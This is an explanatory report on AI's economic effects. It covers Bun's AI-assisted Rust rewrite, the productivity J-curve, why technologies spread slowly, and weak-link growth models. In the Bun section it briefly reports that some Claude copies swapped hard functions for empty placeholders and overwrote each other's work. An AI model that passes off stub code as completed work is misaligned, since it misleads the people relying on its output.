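Developers use Bun to run software written in JavaScript, and it is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

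Sumner began by spending three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For the full job he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. Copies overwrote one another's work, and some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner dealt with these problems mainly by changing the instructions, and rarely repaired the code himself.

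He could do this because Bun already had an automatic test suite that made about a million checks and worked whatever language Bun was written in. Failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so his estimate of the human alternative may favor the company's product. The result is easier to confirm, because Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in July and found the Rust version of Bun inside it, running on millions of devices.

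The speed of Bun's rewrite also removed a source of delay. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why rewrites by hand usually overrun. Colleagues keep adding features to the old program, the new version has to catch up, and a job planned for nine months takes 18 or more. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for the old program to change. Working ten times faster can therefore shorten a rewrite by more than a factor of ten, an effect Amdahl's law doesn't account for.

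Checking the code still took longer than writing it. The new version's first large-scale use began on 17 June, in Claude Code, 45 days after the translation started. Writing the code took about a quarter of that time. In July, the new version was still only a preview for other users.

Bun had nearly everything that most firms lack. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, the tests could detect most mistakes, Claude had access to all the code, and the person in charge could approve the result. Users did not have to change anything. The last missing piece was a capable enough model. An early version of Claude Fable 5 filled that gap, though Sumner had not expected it to succeed. Lack of capability had caused Bun's delay, and the effect followed within weeks once such a model existed.

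Few other jobs come with a million automatic checks. No test suite can check a marketing plan, for example. Even in software, the remaining work can be slow. Brian Elliott, the consultant who spoke to Peck, says that AI has made writing code faster but has not sped up figuring out what to do with it.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms that reorganise may look less productive for a while. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity dips before it climbs, like the letter J. The dip occurs because statisticians count the hours people spend reorganising but mostly not what those hours produce, such as cleaner data, new procedures and trained staff.

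The table shows a firm with 100 workers, each of whom produces $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the work around AI. They then return to their old jobs, and the firm produces 8 per cent more than before.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Output | Output per worker | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | – |
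| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | −$1.0 million |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | −$2.0 million |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $10.8 million | $108,000 | −$1.2 million |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $10.8 million | $108,000 | −$0.4 million |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | $10.8 million | $108,000 | +$0.4 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first year and rises by 20 per cent in the third. These figures understate growth at first and overstate it later. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as an investment worth the $1 million a year it cost, output per worker would stay at $100,000 for the first two years and rise by 8 per cent in the third.

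The project is a good one, but the firm does not come out ahead until the fifth year. A manager who expects to change jobs after three years might sensibly leave it to a successor.

### Telling delay from failure

An obvious objection to the J-curve is that it can explain away any lack of gains. A firm that wastes $2 million on a useless reorganisation has the same figures in years one and two as the firm in the table. If gains don't appear by year three, proponents can always say that the dip is longer than expected.

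The J-curve theory requires firms to be spending heavily on reorganisation, because that hidden investment causes the dip, and people can check now whether they are. If one firm in 20 were doing what the firm in the table did, national productivity would be half a per cent lower than otherwise. But surveys find light use of AI in a few business functions, which suggests that most firms have barely begun to reorganise. For these firms, hardly using AI is a simpler and better explanation of the missing gains so far than the J-curve. It also means that they have not yet made the investments that would pay off later.

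The best test would compare firms that reorganised early with similar firms that did not, as Damron did with fully and partly electrified cotton mills. If the delay explanation is right, the early firms should see gains first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI more broadly tended to perform better commercially. But successful firms also have more money to try new things, so researchers would need to follow the same firms from before the change until several years after it.

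Firms' budgets are another clue. Companies making progress with AI should expand their use of it even before the gains reach their accounts, while those that have given up should cut it. The evidence is mixed. The share of US firms using AI is still rising, and the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. But Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says that companies outside the technology sector are cutting back. According to Peck, Slok's data show flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at large US companies other than the seven biggest technology firms.

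Setting a deadline in advance would also help distinguish failure from delay. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent within three years (by about the end of 2028). If firms that reorganised in 2025 or 2026 have gained nothing by then, failure will be a better explanation than delay. If only the firms that never reorganised have gained nothing, the bottleneck hypothesis will look much stronger.

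## What the cases share and where they differ

Firms have had capable language models for about four years. American factories had good electric motors for about 25 years before the productivity surge of the 1920s. Containers took 10 to 15 years to dominate the main ocean routes, and mobile money was helping Kenyan families within two years. The dates in the table are approximate because people can reasonably disagree about when a technology first worked well enough and when its effects became widespread.

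| Case | Capability | Wide effect | Main bottleneck | Kind of hold-up | Who controlled it | What ended it | Would more capability have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | Mid-1890s | 1920s | Cheap power and factory layout | Capacity, redesign | Power companies, factory owners | Regional networks, new plants | Little after the 1890s |
| Shipping containers | 1956 | Late 1960s to 1970s | Suitable ports and ships | Capacity, redesign, permission | Ports, ship lines, unions, regulators | New ports and ships, common sizes, deals with dockers | No |
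| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | Designed January 2020, proven November 2020 | 2021 in rich countries, later in poor ones | Trials, then doses | Fixed time, then capacity | Regulators, manufacturers, rich governments | Trial results, then more production | Hardly |
| Mobile money in Kenya | 2007 | 2008 to 2011 | None that lasted | Permission, briefly | Central bank | A letter in February 2007 | No |
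| AI that reads scans | Narrow tools by 2016, broad ones in 2026 | Not yet | Narrow tools, and increasingly the rules | Lack of capability, then permission | Developers, regulators, insurers | Not over | Yes |
| Power for AI data centres | Chips ready within months | Growing fast, but behind plan | Grid connections, turbines, transformers | Capacity, permission | Utilities, equipment makers, voters | Not over, though on-site power helps | Partly, by using less power |
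| Language models in firms | From 2022 | Not yet | Reorganising and checking work | Redesign | Managers | Not over | Yes, if people had to check less |

In the first four cases, improving the technology once it worked would have done little to speed up its effects, but in the three AI cases it would help at least somewhat. This contrast may partly reflect which cases people choose to study, since motors and containers are famous examples of delay. The comparison also needs care because the container was good enough in 1956, whereas language models are still improving while firms work out how to use them.

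### Patterns and exceptions

In most of the cases, ending one shortage exposed another. Once ports had cranes, shipping lines needed better ships, and once they had those, American railways became the slow part of the journey. Data centre developers who build gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection then compete for electricians. Kenya is the main exception, because M-Pesa was short only of agents, and only for a while.

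A forecast based only on the first obstacle will usually be too short, but one that adds up the time needed for every obstacle can be too long. If three obstacles each take three years to remove, removing them one after another takes nine years, while working on all three at once takes three. Vaccine makers saved time this way, with help from public money.

Money shortened delays caused by limited capacity much more than it shortened fixed waits. The US government could pay companies to make vaccine early, but collecting two months of safety data still took two months. Spending increases capacity slowly when the suppliers are themselves short of factories, as the turbine makers are. Some waits that look fixed are also caused by limited capacity, such as the time it will take to recruit patients for rentosertib's final trial.

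Permission was the least predictable bottleneck. Kenya's central bank took about six months to let M-Pesa start, while the ruling that made containers pointless on American railways lasted nearly half a century. In farming, the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, says that genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Once farmers could plant it, modified cotton took about ten years to reach 80 per cent of cotton land in the United States and five in South Africa. WIPO attributes the faster spread in South Africa partly to simpler approvals, though farmers there may also have learned from American experience.

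Change usually came faster when one party could make most of the decisions, as Sea-Land did on its Vietnam route and Jarred Sumner did with Bun. But a single decision-maker can also say no, as the American railway regulator did.

Factories and ports were slow to replace old equipment that still worked. Those with the least to replace, such as Japan's small weaving firms and the bombed port of Rotterdam, often adopted new technology first. Britain is a partial exception, because its many old factories switched to electricity fairly quickly once the national grid reached them.

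### Fifteen technologies in 166 countries

Seven cases cannot show how common long delays are. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure them more broadly, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies.

An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), puts the average adoption lag at 47 years and the median at 35, so a minority of very long lags pulls up the average. When one technology was invented ten years after another, its lag was typically 4.3 years shorter. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries did.

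Nobody recorded most of these adoption dates, so the economists inferred them from how quickly use was growing. Their method relies on the fact that use grows very fast in percentage terms when a technology is new to a country, and more slowly later. After they allow for income and a steady trend, the core of their equation is

log of use = a + b × log(t − T)

where t is the current year, T is the year of adoption, b sets the shape of the curve and a sets its height. If b is 1, which is close to the values they use, use is proportional to the number of years since adoption. The table applies this to three invented countries.

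| Country | Use in 1950 | Use in 1960 | Growth | Inferred adoption | Use in 2000, if the pattern holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 20% | 1900 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 100% | 1940 | 60 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 20% | 1900 | 50 |

B's use doubles in ten years, so B must have gone from ten years of adoption to 20. A and C each grow by a fifth, so both must have gone from 50 years to 60. C adopted as early as A but uses the technology half as much. B appears furthest behind in 1960, but it will overtake C because B only started late, while C uses the technology less intensively. On a graph, a longer lag moves the curve to the right and lower intensity moves it down.

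For steam and motor ships, which the economists date to an American patent of 1788, the inferred adoption years are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The curve fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet. Across the whole dataset, only 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology gave usable estimates, and many of the others implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

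The finding that newer technologies arrive sooner is also biased because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983, such as the internet, could not show a lag of more than 20 years, however slowly it reached the last countries. But lags shrank at nearly the same rate among technologies invented before 1950, which had much longer to spread, so the trend is probably real, though its size for the newest technologies is uncertain.

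The 45-year average lag across the 166 countries covers only the time until a technology arrived, and many of those countries were far from where it was invented. American factories waited for most of their gains from electricity after it had arrived. Although the average is close to the four decades that motors took, it would be a mistake to treat it as the normal delay between a capability and its effects.

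### Faster arrival, wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) used the same approach for 25 technologies in 139 countries. It compared 17 rich countries with the rest, and calls the rich group Western although it includes Japan. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted trends imply a typical lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 1970, the lags are about 12 and 16 years, so the gap shrinks from 42 years to four.

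Intensity of use diverged instead. Averaged over all the technologies, it was about half as high in non-Western countries as in Western ones, and the gap was larger for newer inventions. The ratio of non-Western to Western use was about two fifths lower for a technology invented a century after another. The gap may have opened in one step around 1860, but a steady trend fits the data somewhat better.

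In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how soon countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between countries since 1820. Adoption lags mattered most in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use mattered most in the twentieth. So the date a technology arrives can be a poor guide to its effects, as with firms that have bought access to a language model but barely use it.

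Fink and colleagues found signs that the gap in intensity is narrowing. Developing countries' estimated intensity was 98 per cent of the rich-country level for 3G mobile networks and 135 per cent for 4G. However, these figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. Access to the newest networks also remains very unequal. WIPO reports that 12 per cent of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74 per cent of Europeans.

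### Do the lags show bottlenecks?

These averages do not explain why a technology was late, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to. Some of the differences between technologies fit the bottleneck hypothesis. WIPO reports that the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users almost everywhere within days because the internet was already there. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology faster if they already had its predecessors. They also found that education, the type of government and openness to trade mattered.

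Those broader influences are a problem for the hypothesis. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order for one technology as for another. If each technology were held back by its own missing complement, a country might be early with railways and late with telephones. The stable ranking suggests that something more general, such as schooling, government or income, often determines how quickly a country adopts new technologies. One could call good government a complement too, but then the hypothesis would no longer help identify which thing to fix.

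Price can also cause long lags without any bottleneck. Stokey (2021) points out that adoption gets cheaper as a technology improves, so early users make it easier for others to follow. She adds that machines designed to save labour are worth less where wages are low. A machine that costs $5,000 a year and replaces one worker saves $25,000 where the worker earns $30,000. Where the worker earns $3,000, it loses $2,000, even if roads, power and permits are in place. Solar power was expensive for much of its average lag of 56 years in Fink and colleagues' data, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954.

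### The slow technologies that nobody remembers

The electric motor illustrates the selection problem. Historians study it because it eventually changed manufacturing. If it had spread slowly and then disappeared, few people would ask what had held it back.

Suppose 100 technologies have had little effect ten years after they first worked, and 20 of them go on to change the economy while the rest fade away. A historian who studies only those 20 will find that every disappointing start led to success, but in this invented example a forecaster should give a new technology with a disappointing start a one in five chance of success.

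The large datasets have the same weakness. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a collection of 104, partly because data on them covered both rich and poor countries, and then assumed they were representative of all inventions. Technologies that never got beyond a few places are unlikely to qualify. Research on how government policies spread has a similar gap. According to LSE (2016), the policies researchers chose to study had just over 29 adopters on average, and critics call the result a "pro-innovation bias".

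The bias can also make delays look longer than they usually are, because historians have no puzzle to explain when a technology spreads quickly and without trouble. Including M-Pesa reduces the bias a little, as does including failures such as Concorde and South Africa's mobile money services. Comparing places that had the same technology helps more. Mobile money spread quickly in Kenya and slowly in Nigeria, so a study of both countries includes a disappointing result as well as a success.

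### A test for a real bottleneck

Economists who advise poor countries have to decide which of many shortages to fix first. Harvard University's Growth Lab looks for the "binding constraint", the one that holds back growth the most, and notes that it is usually scarce and therefore expensive. The same idea gives a practical test for bottlenecks in technology. If something is a bottleneck, people should be paying a high price or queuing for it, and use of the technology should jump when more of the scarce input becomes available.

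Increasing the supply of something that is not the bottleneck should do little. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani describe how years of schooling rose greatly in Ghana after 1970 while income per person stagnated. Thailand had less schooling than Ghana by 2005, but its income had boomed. Schooling was therefore probably not Ghana's main bottleneck. However, more years in school do not always mean more learning. In six of ten developing countries in one study they cite, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. If the added schooling is poor, stagnant income is only weak evidence that education is not the bottleneck.

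Prices and queues can mislead too. A high price may only reflect what something costs to make. A better sign of a shortage is a price well above that cost, such as the 46 per cent extra one buyer paid for a place in the turbine queue. Where officials set the price or a permit has no price, only the queue will show the shortage. Waiting time is a better measure than the length of the queue, because a queue can include projects that will never be built. Developers have withdrawn most of the power plants they once proposed for the American grid.

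A jump is stronger evidence if it occurs only where the shortage ended. American factories near hydroelectric plants gained from electricity before others did, which is more convincing than the national surge of the 1920s because wages and immigration were also changing then. The test can also miss a bottleneck if two things are scarce at once. If a port installs cranes before any container ships call there, there will be no jump, even though the port could not have handled containers without the cranes.

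Electricity for data centres easily passes the first half of the test because prices are high and waits are long. AI tools for reading scans fail it because American hospitals can choose from more than 1,200 authorised radiology devices. Radiologists' time is scarce and expensive in those hospitals, but the tools have done little to relieve that shortage. This is more consistent with limited tools or restrictive rules than with a shortage of tools.

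Firms don't have to wait for access to language models. If reorganising work is the bottleneck, firms should be bidding up the pay of people who know how to do it, and firms that hire them should start using AI much more than similar firms that don't. If neither happens, the models may not yet be good enough, or the gains may be too small to justify the trouble.

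## How much a few slow tasks can hold back an economy

Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much a faster tool can speed up one project. An economy has more ways around a slow step because people can often use something else instead. For example, when London's dockers refused to handle containers, British shippers sent them through Felixstowe. How much a few slow tasks hold back an economy therefore depends on how easily people can replace those tasks. Economists study this with models of *weak links*, which are tasks that nobody can skip or replace and that limit the output of everything that depends on them.

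### The O-ring theory

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, rubber seals between parts of the rocket, brittle enough to leak. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts. In Kremer's model, making a product takes many steps, and its value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together.

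If ten workers each do their step properly 99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the products come out right. If one of them manages only 50 per cent, the figure falls to 46 per cent, and making the other nine perfect would raise it only to 50. Kremer used this effect to help explain why wages differ so much between countries, since a careful worker is worth more in a team of careful workers.

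Weak links slow AI's benefits more than its harms. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that AI would have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth sped up, but that damage to a single link can be very harmful. For example, someone using AI to hack the financial system needs to find only one way in.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treating AI as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation. In their model, machines can take over tasks in research as well as in production. If AI did every task in both, growth could explode. If a few essential tasks stayed hard to improve, those tasks would limit growth however good the machines became at the rest. These results were theoretical, and Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate the effects in *Past Automation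 and Future A.I.* (2026), using American data since 1950.

### The production function

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a *production function*. With a limited list of tasks, the one that Jones and Tonetti use is

Y = Z × (a₁Y₁^r + a₂Y₂^r + … + aₙYₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and the sign ^ means "to the power of". Y is the economy's total output. Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts done of each task, and the a's are weights for how much each task matters. Z covers anything that raises output across the board, such as better quality. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A task becomes automated when firms switch from people to machines.

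The remaining symbol, σ (sigma), is the *elasticity of substitution*. It measures how far buyers shift towards something when it becomes cheaper. If one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, and firms respond by using about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other, σ is 0.5. The elasticity between left and right shoes is zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they are cheap. The elasticity between two brands of petrol is very high.

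When σ is below one, r is negative, so a task's term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as the amount of that task grows, and output then depends on the other tasks. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with each task's share of costs in place of its share of time. If half of all spending goes on tasks that become ten times more productive, output rises to 1.8 times its old level, and even infinite productivity in those tasks would only double it.

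### What infinite software would be worth

Suppose that a group of tasks accounts for a share s of the economy's spending and becomes infinitely productive. Write V for the output of these tasks and U for the output of all the others. Leaving out Z, which doesn't change,

Y^r = aU^r + bV^r

In competitive markets, each group's share of spending equals its share of this sum, so aU^r = (1 − s)Y^r. As V grows without limit, V^r falls to zero because r is negative. The new level of output, Y*, therefore satisfies (Y*)^r = (1 − s)Y^r. Raising both sides to the power 1/r and dividing by Y gives

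Y*/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows the results as multiples of the original output.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third of the economy | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of the economy | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

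Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would add about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough picture of AI that can do anything a remote worker does with a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of national income, and they assume that half of that, or a third of national income, goes to such work. Making this third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by 19 per cent at σ = 0.3 and more than triples it at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1, the gain has no limit.

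The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, which assumes that the office workers AI replaces do no other work. If they moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the labour available for that work would double. At σ = 0.3, total output would then rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the long run. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do let workers move.

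### How economists estimate σ

Nobody publishes national output figures broken down by task, so economists can't measure σ directly. Jones and Tonetti start from the elasticity between capital and labour, which many economists have estimated. They cite an estimate of 0.3 from a literature review, and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 from two recent papers. They treat these as upper limits on σ because when wages rise, firms automate more tasks as well as using more machinery in tasks they have already automated. This makes capital and labour look easier to swap than individual tasks are. In March 2026 they used 0.3. A later draft used 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

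This is a wide range, because the gain from a third of the economy rises from 19 per cent to about 158 per cent when σ increases from 0.3 to 0.7.

Spending on computers provides a separate check on σ. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. If σ were above one, firms should have responded to cheaper computing by spending a growing share of their money on it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent, but has since fallen to 3 per cent.

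That is decent evidence that σ has been below one for computing, though it isn't precise enough to separate 0.3 from 0.7. The share could also rise again without any change in σ if computers took over many tasks that people do now, which AI companies are trying to achieve.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why fast progress in some industries can leave a whole economy growing slowly. Suppose 100 people either make shirts or cut hair, and customers always want one shirt for every haircut. At first, each worker can make one shirt or give one haircut a day. The number of shirts a worker can make in a day then doubles every ten years, while a haircut takes as long as it did before.

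| Year | Shirts per worker | Shirt makers | Hairdressers | Shirts and haircuts, each | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 30 | 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |

Shirt-making keeps improving at the same rate, but the improvement matters less each decade because fewer people make shirts. Output can never pass 100 shirts and 100 haircuts. Haircuts also become more expensive relative to shirts, which is why economists call this effect *Baumol's cost disease*.

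The same thing can happen in research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by the economist Benjamin Jones in which the research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas. The scientists whose backlog of untested hypotheses has grown since they began using AI may be seeing an early example of this limit.

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, a period in which electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Charles Jones suggests that these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same. He regards this as the pessimistic possibility.

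### Two simulations

In Jones and Tonetti's model, higher output pays for more research, which improves machines faster than it improves people. Machines then take over more tasks, and output rises again. The economists simulated this loop twice. In the first simulation, AI continues the trend of past automation, so machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

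If AI continues the past pattern, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent, a level the economy would otherwise have reached about six years later.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation where all machines improve as computers did, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. If AI can eventually do everything, income becomes infinite before 2060. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. In the slower simulation, these two cases look the same for 75 years.

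Infinite income is a sign that the model is incomplete. It includes people and machines but no land, energy or raw materials, so nothing limits growth once machines can do every task. The faster simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, well above the actual American rate. If growth jumped to that rate now, the effects would presumably come later than the simulated dates.

The results have changed as the economists revised their work, as the table shows.

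| Version, all from 2026 | Income in 2060 if AI continues past automation | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's slides, February | 19% above trend | – |
| Jones and Tonetti, 29 March | 13% above trend | 9.6% |
| Jones's slides, 1 May | 15% above trend | 13% |

These revisions are small compared with the difference between the two simulations, which comes from how strongly each turn of the loop feeds the next. Suppose a 1 per cent gain leads to a further half per cent, then a quarter, and so on. The total never passes 2 per cent. If each gain leads to a larger one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of this feedback in a single number, which is roughly

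(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 per cent is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 per cent is the initial growth of total output. Growth explodes if the result is above one. With σ at 0.3, the result is just below one when x is 1.7 per cent, the rate for private business, and about two when x is 4 per cent, the rate for the computer industry.

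Because its number is just below one, the slower simulation reaches growth of about 19 per cent a year only in the very long run, and so gradually that nobody alive today would see much of the increase. A modest change in σ is also enough to push the number above one. At the private business rate, the number is about 0.9 if σ is 0.2 and 1.3 if σ is 0.5.

### Asking ChatGPT about 1957

To calculate x, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They call the result a "heroic measurement".

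For the car industry, they first asked the chatbot for 100 tasks that had been essential since 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines or attaching tyres. They then asked it to estimate how far the industry had automated each task in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and averaged the estimates to get the automated share for each date. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share of tasks left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 per cent a year.

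From these figures they conclude that automation accounted for most past growth. A firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If both do a job for $10 at the time of the switch, and the machine then improves by 3.6 per cent a year relative to the worker, after ten years the machine does the job for about $7 while the worker would still cost $10. If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

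It is hard to know how far to trust the chatbot's estimates. Many sources describe modern car plants, but few records show what share of factories had automated a given task in 1957. The answer also depends on how finely the chatbot divides the work. If it lists "management" as ten tasks instead of one, the automated share falls, because people still do most managing. The published instructions for the car industry even refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but had not done so by March.

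They also tested a case in which the true rate of automation was only half of ChatGPT's estimate. Machines in private business then improved at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, compared with at least 3.6 in the main estimate, so the central finding almost disappears. Putting half the rate into the feedback formula gives about 0.6, far short of explosive growth.

The historical result also depends on σ. If σ is 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57 per cent of productivity growth. If σ is 0.5, the figure is 134 per cent, so productivity would have fallen. The main estimate has also changed between drafts. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

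None of this affects the formula for infinite software, which uses only a share of spending and a value for σ. But the dates and growth rates in the simulations depend on ChatGPT's estimates, so they are better read as illustrations than forecasts.

### Can people get round the slow tasks?

The elasticity of substitution between tasks may be higher in the long run than in the data. A hospital short of radiologists this month can do little about it, but over 20 years it can train technologists to do some of the work or use tests that don't need a scan. Some tasks disappear altogether, as lighting gas street lamps did when cities installed electric lights.

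The model handles new tasks awkwardly. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks that producers have always had to do, and treat inventions as new ways of doing them, as when a tractor replaces an ox for tilling the soil. They acknowledge that adding a task to the list could easily reduce output, because it would add another possible weak link, which is a strange result for inventions such as the telephone or the aeroplane.

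In the model's defence, it already includes the most important kind of long-run flexibility, replacing people with machines. The fall in computers' share of income also took two decades, long enough for firms to redesign a good deal. The long-run value of σ could still be above 0.3, and it wouldn't have to reach one to change the results a lot.

A low σ may also matter less than it seems. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they gather data. Even when tasks are hard to replace, the machines take over new ones fast enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, and capital's share of income grows.

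### Could automation come faster?

The blog Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because of robots. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The blog also notes that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from modern AI. It argues that the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks (σ) stops mattering once the remaining weak links are not human labour.

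This is partly right. In the model, growth does explode after machines take over the last human tasks. But other limits would remain in the real world. Bayesian Investor itself expects energy to be one of them, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources. The model also leaves out waiting time. Automating every task in a drug trial would still leave much of the delay, because following patients for a year takes a year even if a machine keeps the records.

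Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model because nothing in it is specific to AI. It assumes that new ideas improve machines in every task according to a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. Engine makers, for example, are expanding their factories now because data centres can't get enough power. Past inventors had the same incentive, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. To raise that rate through targeted research, AI would have to make such research more effective than before. Coey thinks this is plausible because AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose what to try next.

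Coey also objects that in the model, either a person or a machine does each task. Radiologists who use RADAR read scans about 30 per cent faster, so AI can speed up a weak link without removing the person. The model could split reading a scan into smaller tasks, some for AI and some for the doctor, but its results would then depend even more on how finely the modeller divides the work.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose numbers grow with investment in AI. The model already lets machines replace people wherever machines are cheaper, so this change would mainly speed up automation. The simulation based on the computer industry, which Jones's February slides did not include, partly captures this effect. Coey acknowledges that it would take an alternative model to displace this one.

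### Research that speeds up other research

Jones and Tonetti treat all ideas as a single kind, so their model can't show what happens if AI improves AI research first. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors that help one another. For example, better AI software can help design better chips, and better chips can run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. But each further discovery in a field tends to be harder to make than the last. Growth explodes if the two effects together are strong enough to overcome this.

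*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, describes a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. It also reports that if AI automated every sector equally, automating 13 per cent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. Its test for explosive growth uses only labour's share of the economy, how quickly discoveries get harder in each field, and the share of tasks automated.

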